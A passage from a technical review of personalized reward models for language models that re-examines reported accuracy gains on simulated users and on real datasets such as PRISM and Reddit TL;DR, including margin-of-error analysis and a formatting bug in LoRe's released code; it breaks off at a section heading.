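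This is weaker evidence for several types than it seems, because a deterministic function is an easy baseline to beat. It has to predict a unanimous vote on every pair, so its squared error on a 70/30 split is at least 0.3² = 0.09. An ordinary shared reward model can predict 70% by giving the two responses a score gap of 0.85, which brings its error on that pair to zero. A fairer test would compare the set with the probabilities from one shared model.

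The method also doesn't use annotators' identities, so it can't recover types of people. Suppose half the population prefers long responses and half prefers warm ones, and each comparison varies only one of these traits. The votes on each comparison split 50/50 whether the people who prefer long responses are the same people who prefer warm ones, the other half of the population, or a random mixture. Halpern and colleagues acknowledge that infinitely many populations can produce the same votes. They aim to represent the population's range of views, and a set that does this well may still not help predict what a particular newcomer will choose.

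### How much variation do the types explain?

None of these experiments measures how much of the variation between people a given number of types explains. Measuring this would require many people to judge the same pairs, and some of them to judge those pairs twice.

The repeats are necessary because some variation comes from people contradicting themselves. Record a choice as 1 if the user picks the first response and 0 otherwise. If the user picks it with probability z and a model predicts q, the expected squared error is

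(z − q)² + z(1 − z).

The second term comes from the user's own inconsistency, and no model can remove it. Two independent answers from the same person differ with probability 2z(1 − z), so half the rate of changed answers is an estimate of this term. Call its average N. Let E₁ be the average squared error from predicting everyone's choice with the population's vote share on that pair, and E_k the error from predicting it with k types. Then

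share of variation explained = (E₁ − E_k) / (E₁ − N).

Suppose E₁ is 0.24, three types reduce the error to 0.22, and people change their answers 36% of the time, so N is 0.18. The three types then explain 0.02 / 0.06, or a third, of the lasting variation between people. Without the correction for inconsistency, they would appear to explain only 0.02 / 0.24, or 8%.

Researchers have to measure the errors on held-out data, as with any choice of the number of types. They would learn the types from one set of pairs, place each person among those types using some of that person's choices, and test the predictions on the person's remaining choices. Community Alignment would be a good dataset to start with, since many of its annotators judged the same responses. Asking some of them to judge those responses again would give an estimate of N.

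## How large are the gains on simulated users?

In tests on simulated users, the best personalized model has usually beaten the shared model by 3 to 37 percentage points. Much of that spread comes from how much disagreement the researchers built into the users. A personalized model can also do worse than the shared model when new users supply only a few examples.

### Users built from ten reward models

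Bose and colleagues tested LoRe on PersonalLLM, whose simulated users are weighted mixes of ten reward models. They trained on 45 comparisons from each of 1,000 users, then fitted weights for 1,000 new users using nine comparisons from each. The table shows accuracy for the new users at three levels of diversity, set by α.

| Model | Users differ most (α = 0.001) | α = 0.01 | Users differ least (α = 0.1) |
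|---|---|---|---|
| Off-the-shelf | 76.1% | 77.8% | 83.7% |
| Shared | 86.4% | 87.2% | 93.1% |
| VPL | 86.5% | 84.1% | 92.8% |
| PAL | 86.5% | 87.1% | 91.8% |
| LoRe | 93.3% | 93.6% | 96.1% |

LoRe's personal gain is 6.9 points when users differ most and 3.0 when they differ least. The retraining gain is larger in both cases, at 10.3 and 9.4 points, so most of the improvement over the off-the-shelf model comes from retraining the shared model, even with users designed to disagree.

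The shared model is 86% accurate even though each user follows one of ten different reward models. This is probably because every comparison pairs the user's highest-scored response out of eight with their lowest-scored one, and reward models tend to agree about very good and very bad responses. These users never contradict themselves, so 100% accuracy is possible and personalization could add up to 13.6 points, of which LoRe gains about half.

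VPL and PAL gain almost nothing over the shared model. At α = 0.01, VPL is 93.9% accurate for the users it trained on but 84.1% accurate for new ones, so it learned the training users' preferences without learning to infer a new user's.

The new users in this test closely resemble the training users. At α = 0.001, nearly every user copies one of ten reward models, so about 100 of the 1,000 training users have almost the same preferences as any given new user. LoRe's task is then close to identifying which of ten types already seen in training a new user belongs to. At α = 0.1, users still put most of their weight on one or two reward models, although Bose and colleagues call these preferences "near uniform". (The squares of a user's ten weights add up to 0.55 on average, compared with 0.1 for equal weights and 1 for a user who copies one model.) If users were more alike, the gain would probably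 be less than 3 points.

### Users with thirteen likes and dislikes

Barreto and colleagues simulated users with simple rules based on 13 features of a response that a program can compute exactly, such as its length or how many of its words are synonyms of words in the prompt. Each user likes (+1) or dislikes (−1) each feature and always picks the response with the higher total. This allows 2¹³ = 8,192 different users.

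The setting p is the probability that a user likes any given feature. At p = 0.5, every user has an equally common opposite, so opinion on every pair splits evenly and no shared model can exceed 50% accuracy. As p approaches 1, users become more alike. For most tests, the researchers set p to 0.7, trained on 60 users and tested on 500 new ones. Their reward-feature model wasn't given the 13 features, so it had to learn its own from users' choices. The shared model was 62.6% accurate.

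| Examples from each new user | Accuracy of the reward-feature model | Personal gain (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54.8% | −7.8 |
| 3 | 57.5% | −5.1 |
| 5 | 58.9% | −3.7 |
| 10 | 70.5% | +7.9 |
| 30 | 76.6% | +14.0 |
| 90 | 79.0% | +16.4 |

With five examples or fewer, new users would be better off with the shared model. Barreto and colleagues note that many combinations of 13 tastes can explain so few choices. Pulling a new user's weights toward the population average would probably have prevented most of the loss, but the fitting rule they describe doesn't do this. The gain from 30 examples is uncertain because accuracy varied widely between the five runs.

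Both models did worse as users became more diverse, but the reward-feature model's accuracy hardly changed if it had at least 32 learned features, so the gain from personalization grew as users disagreed more. Two dimensions were enough for real choices in Cai and colleagues' tests, but these simulated users were designed to have 13 independent tastes. Training on more users also helped, as the researchers' theory predicts.

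Some other ways of adapting did worse than not adapting at all. Two versions of a neural network with personal weights were 55% and 52% accurate after ten examples, and only 57% and 56% after 100. The language models that performed no better than guessing on these users did better in a follow-up test, where the user always chose the response that GPT-4 had rated more helpful. But the examples still didn't help. Gemini 1.5 Pro was 63.4% accurate without examples and 62.0% with ten, apparently because its predictions depended on its existing standard for a good response and not on the user's choices.

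### Reward models as users

In a harder test, Barreto and colleagues used existing reward models as the users, eight on one dataset and ten on PersonalLLM. They trained on all but one of these users, then adapted to the held-out one with 50 examples. In LoRe's test, by contrast, new users are new mixtures of components already seen in training. The reward-feature model matched or beat the shared model in most cases, a weaker result than with the 13 features.

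Even this result may overstate the benefit of personalization, because the researchers kept only the pairs on which at least three reward models disagreed with the majority. With eight reward models, the remaining pairs split 5–3 or 4–4. On a 4–4 pair, the reward model simulating the unseen user agrees with three of the other seven and disagrees with four, so a shared model that had perfectly learned the majority view of those seven would get every such pair wrong.

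Barreto and colleagues expect a larger advantage with real people, because each reward model averages many people's opinions, which smooths out their differences. That could be true, but real people are also less consistent than reward models.

### Where the 36% difference comes from

Dong and colleagues compared eight methods on two simulated datasets, P-SOUPS and PersonalLLM, and on the real labelers of Reddit TL;DR. They report that performance differences between methods "could reach 36%" when users strongly disagree. They don't name the two methods, but the dataset must be P-SOUPS, where users disagree about nearly everything. The best method there, which learns an embedding for each user together with the reward model, was 86% accurate. A model given the user's ID in the prompt was 50% accurate, 36 points lower. The shared model was 49% accurate, so the best method improved on it by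 37 points.

All these users were in the training data, so the 37-point gain doesn't measure improvement for unseen users. The gain also depended on having a lot of data. The table shows the user-embedding method's personal gain, in percentage points, as the training set grew.

| Dataset | Users | 1,000 samples | 10,000 samples | Largest training set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P-SOUPS | Simulated | +5 | +33 | +37 (50,000) |
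| PersonalLLM | Simulated | +6 | +9 | +14 (100,000) |
| Reddit TL;DR | Real | −2 | +6 | +4 (35,000) |

The same method gained 37 points on simulated users with opposed preferences and 4 points on real people. Its 68% accuracy on TL;DR was only 3 points higher than that of a pre-trained reward model that Dong and colleagues used without training it on that dataset.

The gains vary widely between users. On PersonalLLM, the embedding method did not improve accuracy for one of the eight users but raised it by 30 points for another. The shared model was 35% accurate for the user who most often disagreed with the majority. The embedding method raised this to 57%, while a separate model trained only on that user's choices reached 71%. Sharing information between users helps most of them, but it can shift predictions for an unusual user toward the majority's preferences.

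### Newcomers and their nearest neighbors

For new users, Dong and colleagues report results only on PersonalLLM.

| Method | 30 examples | 100 examples | 300 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared model | 74% | 74% | 74% |
| Most similar existing user's model | 73% | 74% | 75% |
| Shared model, fine-tuned on the new user | 71% | 73% | 72% |
| Group preference optimization | 83% | 85% | 85% |

Zhao and colleagues' group preference optimization improved accuracy over the shared model by 9 points with 30 examples from a new user and by 11 points with 100. The result with 100 examples matched the 85% accuracy of a separate model trained on all of a user's data. Fine-tuning the shared model on the new user's examples made it slightly worse.

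Borrowing the most similar user's model made almost no difference. This dataset has only eight users, so a newcomer's closest match may still disagree with them often. A much larger pool may not help much either. Zollo and colleagues gave a chatbot a database of 10,000 simulated users with 50 rated prompts each. For each new user, it found the 20 most similar people and used three responses those people preferred as examples. The new users liked its answers only slightly more than when it used examples from their own short histories, which were mostly about unrelated topics.

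On the other datasets, group preference optimization didn't repeat its success, even for users in the training data. With the largest training sets, it was 51% accurate on P-SOUPS, barely better than guessing. On TL;DR it was 59% accurate, 5 points below the shared model.

### PAL's 36% gain for unseen users

Chen and colleagues report that PAL is 36% more accurate than the previous best method for unseen users on a version of Reddit TL;DR with simulated preferences, in which summary length decides every choice. They took 31 labelers with at least 100 comparisons each, randomly assigned 70% of them to prefer longer summaries and the rest to prefer shorter ones, and relabeled every comparison accordingly. Only the posts, the summaries and the grouping of comparisons by labeler came from the original data.

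With ten examples from each new user, PAL was 91.6% accurate, about 36 percentage points better than an earlier method, a personalized form of direct preference optimization (55.3%). But the earlier method treats all new users alike, and it did no better than the ordinary, unpersonalized version (55.4%). The comparison therefore shows the benefit of adapting to new users, but not whether PAL adapts better than other methods that do so.

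Even 55% is a weak baseline. About 70% of the users prefer longer summaries, so a shared rule that always picks the longer one would be right about 70% of the time. PAL's gain over that rule is about 22 points.

The results were very different when Bose and colleagues tested PAL on the labelers' actual choices. Its gain for unseen users was 4.9 points with 100 comparisons from each training user and −0.5 points with 150.

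### Why simulated gains are larger

Researchers who simulate users can make the possible gain almost as large as they like. Chen and colleagues did this openly with the AI-generated images in Pick-a-Pic. They added color filters to images and assigned half the users to prefer blue and half to prefer red. When they filtered the most images, the personalized model PAL was 95.2% accurate, compared with 75.4% for a shared model. The 20-point gain mainly reflects how many images they filtered.

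Disagreement among some simulated users may be more realistic. Zollo and colleagues put opinion-survey questions to their simulated users and compared the spread of answers with that of the US public. The match scored 0.839, where 1 is perfect, which is higher than any language model scored in the study that introduced the test. But a personalized model has to learn one person's combination of tastes, and a comparison of whole populations doesn't show that any one simulated user has a combination that a real person might have.

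Simulated users' perfect consistency raises the possible gain and also makes each example more informative. In PAL, 70% of users prefer longer summaries. If users always follow their preference, a single comparison reveals it. If they chose against it 20% of the time, the rate implied by the small retest of real users in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, one comparison would no longer be conclusive.

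| What the model uses | Accuracy with no slips | Accuracy with 20% slips |
|---|---|---|
| The majority's preference | 70% | 62% |
| One choice by the user | 100% | 68% |
| The user's true preference | 100% | 80% |

One example from a user now raises accuracy by 6 points instead of 30. This is only a third of the 18 points still possible, because two choices by the same person match only 68% of the time. More examples would raise accuracy to 80%, but users with 13 tastes would need many more examples than users with one taste.

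The simulated users' preferences also often have the mathematical form that the model assumes. PersonalLLM generates its users with non-negative weights that add up to 1, as LoRe assumes. Barreto and colleagues define their users' preferences as weighted sums of features, and the reward-feature model has the same form. In both cases the new users come from the same formula as the training users. Real people may care about humor only in some conversations, or want detail only up to a point, and no fixed set of weights on humor and detail would describe them. A matching form doesn't guarantee a gain, though. PAL's default version has the same form as LoRe but gained nothing on PersonalLLM.

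### What simulations can establish

Failures on simulated users are often more informative than successes. If a method can't adapt to users who disagree sharply and never make mistakes, it probably won't adapt to real people either, unless the researchers tuned it badly. By this standard, putting a user ID in the prompt looks like a poor way to personalize a reward model. A success shows that the method can find differences between users when they exist and are visible in the data. Zollo and colleagues defend their simulation on similar grounds by comparing it to ImageNet, a collection of labeled photos that drove progress in image recognition even though some of its tasks, such as telling apart 120 breeds of dog, were unrealistic.

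Simulations also let researchers change one condition at a time. Barreto and colleagues varied the diversity of the training users while keeping the new users the same, to imitate a developer whose paid raters differ from its customers. Both models did worse when the two groups didn't match, but the shared model's performance dropped much more. This suggests that personalization can partly make up for unrepresentative raters, at least when the raters' choices still reveal the tastes that matter to customers.

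Unlike a dataset of human choices, a simulated user can also judge responses that nobody has rated before. Barreto and colleagues used this to test whether better predictions lead to better answers. They had two language models write a total of 40 responses to each prompt. The shared model and the reward-feature model, which was adapted to 30 examples from each user, each selected a response, and the user's true scoring rule determined which was better. Users preferred the personalized model's selection more often, and its advantage grew when there were more responses to choose from.

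## How large are the gains on real people?

The best personalized models are about 1 to 2 percentage points more accurate at predicting real people's choices than a shared model trained from the same base on the same choices. Retraining the shared model typically adds about 5 points, even for people who have supplied no examples. Some papers report larger gains from personalization, but the models they compare also differ in other ways.

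### Six methods on the same data

Cai and colleagues tested six personalized methods on real people's choices. They used 1,287 PRISM participants and 40 Reddit TL;DR labelers, and randomly split each group into seen and unseen halves 20 times. Each unseen PRISM participant supplied about half of their conversations as adaptation examples, and each unseen TL;DR labeler supplied 50 comparisons. The table shows average accuracy for unseen users, with the personal gain in brackets. The two TL;DR columns differ in how many comparisons each training user supplied.

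| Model | PRISM | TL;DR, 100 per training user | TL;DR, 150 per training user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off-the-shelf (Skywork) | 59.5% | 62.6% | 62.6% |
| Shared | 64.2% | 67.8% | 68.2% |
| Group preference optimization | 64.2% (0.0) | 68.0% (+0.2) | 68.6% (+0.4) |
| VPL | 64.0% (−0.2) | 67.7% (−0.1) | 67.9% (−0.3) |
| PAL | 61.4% (−2.8) | 65.9% (−1.9) | 66.7% (−1.5) |
| LoRe | 63.1% (−1.1) | 68.6% (+0.8) | 68.8% (+0.6) |
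| SynthesizeMe, prompted | 63.4% (−0.8) | 66.3% (−1.5) | 66.3% (−1.9) |
| SynthesizeMe, trained | 64.5% (+0.3) | 68.0% (+0.2) | 68.0% (−0.2) |
| Meta reward modeling | 64.9% (+0.7) | 69.0% (+1.2) | 69.5% (+1.3) |

Retraining adds 4.7 points on PRISM and 5.2 or 5.6 on TL;DR. Meta reward modeling, the researchers' own method, adds another 0.7 points on PRISM and 1.2 or 1.3 on TL;DR. More than four-fifths of the combined improvement over the off-the-shelf model therefore comes from retraining. The other methods gain less than a point or lose accuracy. SynthesizeMe's scores are a little harder to compare because it starts from an ordinary chatbot model instead of Skywork, and because the researchers used only a quarter of each user's test comparisons to save time.

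Meta reward modeling scores even higher with a newer version of Skywork, reaching 65.2% on PRISM and 69.6% on the first TL;DR setting. Those scores are 1.0 and 1.8 points above the shared model's, but the shared model apparently uses the older Skywork, and Cai and colleagues report no shared model built on the newer one. Switching versions adds 0.3 and 0.6 points to meta reward modeling's scores, so about a third of its gain over the shared model comes from the better base. The same mismatch affects the paper's claim of a roughly 1.5% relative improvement over the best competing method. With the older Skywork, meta reward modeling leads the next best method by 0.4 points on PRISM and by 0.4 or 0.7 on TL;DR.

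Part of the PRISM gain also depends on giving extra weight during training to users who are hard to predict. Without this weighting, accuracy was 64.5%, only 0.3 points above the shared model.

Unseen users were no harder to predict than people in the training data. The shared model was 64.3% accurate for seen PRISM users and 64.2% for unseen ones, and no method's accuracy differed by more than 0.6 points between the two groups on either dataset. Seen TL;DR labelers had supplied two or three times as many comparisons as unseen ones, yet the models predicted their choices no better. In one of LoRe's tests on simulated users, however, VPL was nearly 10 points less accurate for unseen users than for seen ones. With real people, the methods seem to have trouble finding a personal signal at all.

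The shared model itself could improve a lot. If the five TL;DR labelers in Dong and colleagues' analysis are typical, the best possible shared model would be 77% to 85% accurate, 9 to 17 points better than this one. Perfect personalization would add another 5 to 13 points, and meta reward modeling gains about one of those.

### A second test with a smaller base model

Lee and colleagues compared their method, variational reward factorization, with several of the same competitors. They started from Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, and averaged their results over five runs. On PRISM, they trained on 623 people and tested on 623 others, who each supplied about ten adaptation examples. Variational reward factorization was 61.6% accurate for these unseen users, compared with 60.2% for the shared model. On TL;DR, with 150 comparisons from each training user, the figures were 62.4% and 60.4%.

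The table compares the two papers' gains from personalization for unseen users, in percentage points. The TL;DR columns use 150 comparisons per training user.

| Method | PRISM, Cai and colleagues | PRISM, Lee and colleagues | TL;DR, Cai and colleagues | TL;DR, Lee and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VPL | −0.2 | −1.4 | −0.3 | −3.7 |
| PAL | −2.8 | +0.6 | −1.5 | +0.2 |
| LoRe | −1.1 | −0.5 | +0.6 | +0.6 |
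| The paper's own method | +0.7 | +1.4 | +1.3 | +2.0 |

PAL's gain on PRISM differs by 3.4 points between the two papers, which is more than any gain in the table. The two groups used different base models and built PRISM pairs differently, and they may also have taken different care in tuning each method. In both papers, the researchers' own method comes first. Each may well be the best of the methods in its paper, but researchers usually know how to get the most out of their own method, and neither group tested the other's.

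The gain from variational reward factorization also depends on how it is trained. Lee and colleagues removed the adjustment that makes the model less confident when its reward dimensions disagree, and accuracy on unseen PRISM users fell to 58.1%, about 2 points below the shared model. Removing the term that keeps the reward dimensions distinct had almost the same effect.

The same method gained 4.6 points on the most diverse simulated users in PersonalLLM, roughly two to three times its gain on real people. Its accuracy on TL;DR is about the same as the 62.6% the off-the-shelf Skywork model achieved in Cai and colleagues' test. The two tests used different samples of pairs, but a developer could probably have matched the personalized model by picking a better reward model, without collecting any data.

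We can't estimate the retraining gain from Lee and colleagues' results, because their untrained baseline is a plain language model that scores a response by how probable its words are. This baseline was 54.9% accurate on PRISM. Training a shared model added 5.3 points, but some of that gain came from turning a language model into a reward model.

Pairwise accuracy may understate the method's improvement. Across seen and unseen PRISM users, the average logarithmic penalty fell from 0.686 for the shared model to 0.635. A model that predicts 50% every time has a penalty of 0.693. The shared model did barely better, even though it picked the right response 60% of the time, because it was too often confident and wrong. Some of the improvement could therefore come from more cautious predictions rather than from knowing the user. Lee and colleagues could check this by making the shared model's probabilities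 similarly cautious.

### Why prompted judges gain more

Ryan and colleagues report that SynthesizeMe improves accuracy on Chatbot Arena by 4.4 points. This figure is for a language model prompted to judge responses, with no training on the dataset. Llama 3.3 70B was 62.0% accurate with SynthesizeMe's prompt, compared with 57.6% when the prompt contained a running list of insights about the user, modeled on ChatGPT's memory feature. A shared reward model they trained from the same Llama model was 71.5% accurate without any information about the user.

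Adding SynthesizeMe to trained reward models made little difference. The table shows the results for the full method, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Dataset and base model | Shared model | Shared model with SynthesizeMe | Personal gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, 3B | 69.0% ± 5.3 | 66.5% ± 5.5 | −2.5 |
| Chatbot Arena, 8B | 68.3% ± 5.5 | 69.7% ± 5.3 | +1.4 |
| Chatbot Arena, 70B | 71.5% ± 5.1 | 72.2% ± 5.3 | +0.7 |
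| PRISM, 3B | 61.7% ± 1.7 | 61.2% ± 1.7 | −0.4 |
| PRISM, 8B | 64.3% ± 1.7 | 62.7% ± 1.7 | −1.6 |
| PRISM, 70B | 63.5% ± 1.7 | 63.4% ± 1.7 | −0.1 |

The six gains average −0.4 points. Ryan and colleagues acknowledge that the improvements fall within the confidence intervals, and mainly recommend SynthesizeMe for prompted judges. The Chatbot Arena test is especially small. The trained models' scores are all consistent with a test set of 284 pairs, so the gain of 1.4 points is four more correct predictions and the gain of 0.7 is two. The trained models also had little training with SynthesizeMe's prompts on this dataset, because only 18% of the training comparisons came from users with enough data to produce one.

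These test users are not strictly unseen, because the shared model trained on all their choices except the held-out comparisons. This probably matters little, since Cai and colleagues found almost no difference between seen and unseen users.

Group preference optimization, VPL and PAL did much worse on this benchmark. With the 8B model, they were 54% to 58% accurate on PRISM, against 64% for the shared model. But the shared model was trained on the full datasets and the others on the filtered benchmark, so the comparison also reflects how much data each model had.

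A user's examples help a prompted judge more than a trained model, probably because they also show the judge what most users in the dataset prefer. Suppose nearly everyone prefers short answers. Seeing a few of one user's choices will improve the judge's predictions, but almost any other user's choices would reveal the same preference. A trained shared model already favors short answers, so it can gain only from what is unusual about the user. Part of the prompted judge's improvement may therefore be a gain that training a shared model would also produce. Giving the judge a different user's examples would show how large that part is.

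### P-GenRM's larger gains

Zhang and colleagues achieved the largest improvements on real choices with P-GenRM, a model that writes a description of the user and a set of scoring criteria before it scores the responses. They tested it on the same benchmark that Ryan and colleagues used, and they retrained the competing models.

| Model | Chatbot Arena, 8B | Chatbot Arena, 70B | PRISM, 8B | PRISM, 70B |
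|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | 67.2% | 71.1% | 63.3% | 63.4% |
| Shared with SynthesizeMe | 69.8% | 72.1% | 62.8% | 63.7% |
| P-GenRM, one scoring | 72.7% | 73.4% | 65.3% | 66.2% |
| P-GenRM, 24 scorings | 75.9% | – | 68.1% | – |

The paper's headline improvement of 2.31% is the average gap between P-GenRM with one scoring and the shared model with SynthesizeMe. The average gap over the plain shared model is larger, at 3.1 points. The further 3% from extra computation is P-GenRM's average gain over its own single scoring when it combines 24 scorings, eight of them based on similar users. With both gains, the 8B version of P-GenRM beats the shared model by 8.7 points on Chatbot Arena and 4.8 on PRISM.

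These differences are between two whole systems that differ in more than personalization. The shared model outputs a number directly, while P-GenRM writes out its reasoning first. P-GenRM was also trained on evaluations written by o3, a much stronger OpenAI model, then with reinforcement learning, and finally with extra training on hard examples. Without the training on hard examples, it was 63.8% accurate on PRISM, just 0.5 points above the shared model. With only the o3 evaluations, it was 57.1% accurate, well below the shared model. A fair test of personalization would compare P-GenRM with a version trained the same way but without any information about the user.

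In the nearest thing to such a test, Zhang and colleagues trained separate versions of P-GenRM that were given one, two, three or four of each user's past choices. These versions were respectively 59.8%, 64.6%, 72.7% and 72.5% accurate on Chatbot Arena. The shared model is more accurate than the first two, so written reasoning alone does not explain P-GenRM's advantage, and the user's history seems to matter. Oddly, the third choice adds 8 points and the fourth adds nothing. The researchers suggest that three choices may reveal a pattern that two do not, but the training procedure may instead suit prompts with three examples.

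Zhang and colleagues also ran a more controlled comparison on 15% of PRISM, using o3 as a prompted judge and varying only the user information in its prompt. Without any personal information, o3 was 62.4% accurate.

| Information about the user | Accuracy | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Demographics | 63.3% | +0.9 |
| Description inferred from past choices | 64.0% | +1.6 |
| The user's own statement of how the AI should respond | 64.2% | +1.8 |
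| Description, statement and the user's ratings of what matters | 66.2% | +3.8 |

The gain from the inferred description is in the same range as the best results for trained models. The combined gain is larger, but it depends on a survey that PRISM's participants filled in, and most new chatbot users have not done anything similar. The earlier caution about prompted judges also applies here, because people often ask in their statements for things that nearly everyone wants, such as truthful answers.

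### Twenty-eight volunteers

Shenfeld and colleagues report that, with fewer than ten answers from a new user, PReF scored 10% to 15% higher than a shared model on PRISM. The score is the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. This gain can't be compared with the accuracies above because the measure is different and the preferences came from language models playing the participants. On the participants' real choices, Lee and colleagues found PReF so unstable that they left it out of some of their comparisons.

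In the same paper, Shenfeld and colleagues also ran a test with 28 volunteers, who chose between two answers to each of 30 prompts. They used each volunteer's first 15 choices to estimate that person's weights. For the last 15 prompts, one answer was the default from OpenAI's GPT-4o and the other was a version revised to suit those weights. Volunteers preferred the revised answer 67% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval from 57.4% to 76.6%.

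This is useful evidence because people judged answers that the system had produced for them, whereas the accuracy tests only measure how well a model predicts old choices. But those answers were compared with GPT-4o's default answers, not with answers revised to suit the average volunteer. If most volunteers liked more detailed answers, for example, a single shared revision would also have beaten the default. The 67% includes any gain that such a revision would have produced, so personalization could account for anywhere from none to most of it.

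### A benchmark where the asker's needs decide

*Personalized RewardBench* instead uses pairs of answers that differ mainly in whether they meet one person's needs. Its 2,830 questions were posted online by real people, and each comes with a list of points the asker wanted covered. Gemini-3-Flash wrote one answer that covered those points and another that deliberately avoided them. For meeting the asker's needs, human annotators rated the first kind of answer 4.8 to 4.9 out of 5 and the second kind 1.4 to 1.5. The gap in general helpfulness was much smaller, with averages of 4.9 to 5.0 for the first kind and 4.3 to 4.6 for the second.

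No model passed 76% accuracy, and the best, Gemini-3-Flash, scored 72% to 76% depending on the subject. In the main test, the researchers withheld the user's profile, which consists of up to ten earlier questions, because ordinary reward models are not trained to use one. The scores therefore measure how well a model can predict a user's needs from the question alone.

A separate test supplied the asker's profile of earlier questions. Adding these questions directly to the model's input lowered accuracy. The researchers then trained a second model to turn the profile into a list of points the asker would probably want covered. With this list, the reward models recovered the lost accuracy and often did better than without a profile. The test measures whether a system can use a known profile, which is necessary for personalization.

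The benchmark does not measure how much the skill would help across ordinary requests, because it always pairs an answer that meets the asker's needs with one that misses them. Suppose only 10% of ordinary comparisons are like this, and the profile makes no difference to the rest. Raising accuracy on that 10% from 76% to 98% would raise overall accuracy by 2.2 points.

Accuracy gaps between different kinds of model don't always come from personalization. In the main test, VPL was 67.3% accurate on lifestyle questions, compared with 57.5% for a shared model trained on the same Chatbot Arena data. VPL had no user profile, so knowing the user can't explain this gap of nearly 10 points. Differences in how the models work can evidently produce gaps much larger than the gains from personalization on PRISM and TL;DR.

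### How much could be chance?

A measured accuracy varies with the comparisons that happen to be in the test. For n independent pairs and a true accuracy of p, the 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n).

For 63% accuracy on 15,754 test pairs, the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.63 × 0.37 / 15,754), or about ±0.75 points. A 0.7-point gain from personalization is smaller than the margin on either model's score. With the 284 pairs in the Chatbot Arena test, the margin is more than ±5 points.

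The true margin is wider because pairs from the same person are not independent. If a model misjudges someone's taste, it tends to get many of that person's pairs wrong. The usual correction multiplies the margin by √(1 + (m − 1)ρ), where m is the number of pairs per user and ρ is the correlation between a model's successes on two pairs from the same user. With 10 pairs per user and a correlation of 0.05, the margin grows from ±0.75 to ±0.90.

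The effect is much larger on TL;DR, which has thousands of pairs but only 40 people. Cai and colleagues tested an off-the-shelf model that was the same in every split, but its accuracy on the unseen half varied with a standard deviation of 0.8 points, depending on which 20 labelers were in it. This implies that accuracy for individual labelers varies with a standard deviation of about 5 points. For a new group of 20 labelers, the margin would therefore be about 1.96 × 5 / √20, or ±2.2 points, however many pairs each of them judged.

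Fortunately, comparing two models on the same pairs removes much of this noise. If a test happens to contain many difficult pairs or unpredictable people, both models' scores fall and the difference between them changes little. Only the pairs on which the models pick different responses affect the difference. If d is the share of such pairs and the gain is small, the margin on the gain is approximately

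1.96 × √(d / n).

The table applies this to 15,754 independent pairs.

| Test | 95% margin on the difference (points) |
|---|---|
| Each model on its own set of pairs | ±1.07 |
| Same pairs, models disagree on 20% | ±0.70 |
| Same pairs, models disagree on 10% | ±0.49 |
| Same pairs, models disagree on 5% | ±0.35 |

If the shared and personalized models disagree on 10% of pairs, a gain of 0.7 points means only the personalized model is right on 5.35% of all pairs and only the shared model is right on 4.65%. A test of this size could distinguish that from no gain, so overlapping error bars on two separate scores don't prove that the difference is due to chance.

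Even with this approach, the gains on the smallest tests remain uncertain. P-GenRM and the shared model work so differently that they might disagree on a quarter of pairs. If so, and if Zhang and colleagues also used 284 Chatbot Arena pairs, the margin of error on their 5.5-point gain would be about ±5.8 points. For PRISM, the width of Ryan and colleagues' intervals suggests a test set of about 3,000 pairs. The margin there would be about ±1.8 points, slightly less than the 2-point gain from a single scoring.

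Repeating the random split helps less than it appears to, because every split reuses the same people. Cai and colleagues report that the version of their method with the newer Skywork beats the best competitor by a statistically significant margin over 20 splits, but a test that counts those splits as 20 independent experiments will understate the uncertainty. It is better to calculate the gain for each person, average those gains, and base the margin of error on how much they vary. If the gain had a standard deviation of 3 points across TL;DR labelers, the margin of error for 40 of them would be ±0.9 points, and the 1.2-point gain would only just exceed it.

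## Do the reported gains come from adapting to the individual?

The ten-point gain reported for LoRe on unseen PRISM users is probably not real. In November 2026, Eldagla and colleagues reported an error in the code released with the LoRe paper. The paper, by Bose and colleagues in 2025, had reported that LoRe was 71.0% accurate for these users, compared with 61.0% for a shared model, even though each user had supplied only about four examples. It also reported gains of 6.2 and 2.4 points in two tests on Reddit TL;DR.

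### Brackets around the wrong answer

The code stored each chosen response as plain text but each rejected response as a list, so the reward model received rejected responses inside square brackets and quotation marks. If a user preferred "Try the soup" to "Try the salad", the model received Try the soup and ['Try the salad']. A model could identify the preferred response by its lack of brackets, without learning anything about what people like. The held-out comparisons had the same flaw, so testing on them didn't expose it.

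With this error, the released code was about 98% accurate on held-out comparisons. Eldagla and colleagues then formatted both responses the same way and discarded 151 of the 12,999 conversation turns because they had no rejected response. Accuracy fell to about 59%, no better than the off-the-shelf model. A score of 98% should raise suspicion, since the ten people in the *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* retest repeated their own choices only 68% of the time.

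Running the released code gives 98%, but the LoRe paper reported 71.0%, and it isn't clear why the two differ. The preprocessing error also doesn't fully explain the ten-point gap between LoRe and the shared model. A single scoring rule is enough to detect brackets, so the shared model should also have scored close to 98%, not 61.0%. According to Eldagla and colleagues, private correspondence with LoRe's developers indicates that the error affected the published accuracies. LoRe also appeared as a poster at a 2025 machine-learning workshop, but there seems to be no public correction or revised paper.

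Eldagla and colleagues fixed a second fault in the same code. LoRe can include a penalty that keeps its reward dimensions close to the scoring rule of the off-the-shelf model. The code took that rule from a column of weights in an internal layer instead of from the layer that outputs the score.

Other researchers have not reproduced the PRISM gain. The table shows LoRe's personal gain for unseen users, in percentage points, in three papers.

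| Dataset | Bose and colleagues | Cai and colleagues | Lee and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | +10.0 | −1.1 | −0.5 |
| TL;DR, 100 comparisons per training user | +6.2 | +0.8 | +2.0 |
| TL;DR, 150 comparisons per training user | +2.4 | +0.6 | +0.6 |
| PersonalLLM, most diverse users | +6.9 | – | −1.9 |

The last row casts some doubt on LoRe's results with simulated users too. Lee and colleagues found that LoRe did worse than the shared model at all three levels of diversity in PersonalLLM, while their own method did better at all three. They trained all the weights of a small language model, whereas LoRe's developers froze the weights of a larger one, so this wasn't an exact repeat. Eldagla and colleagues don't say whether the formatting error affected the PersonalLLM or TL;DR results.

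LoRe's gain on PRISM was also larger because its baseline was weak. Its shared model was 61.0% accurate for unseen users, while Cai and colleagues reached 64.2% with theirs. Raj, using a different base model, reached 64.0% on 278 people who were not in the training data. The studies constructed their pairs differently, but a better shared model might have reduced LoRe's ten-point gain by about three points.

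### Setting the personal part to zero

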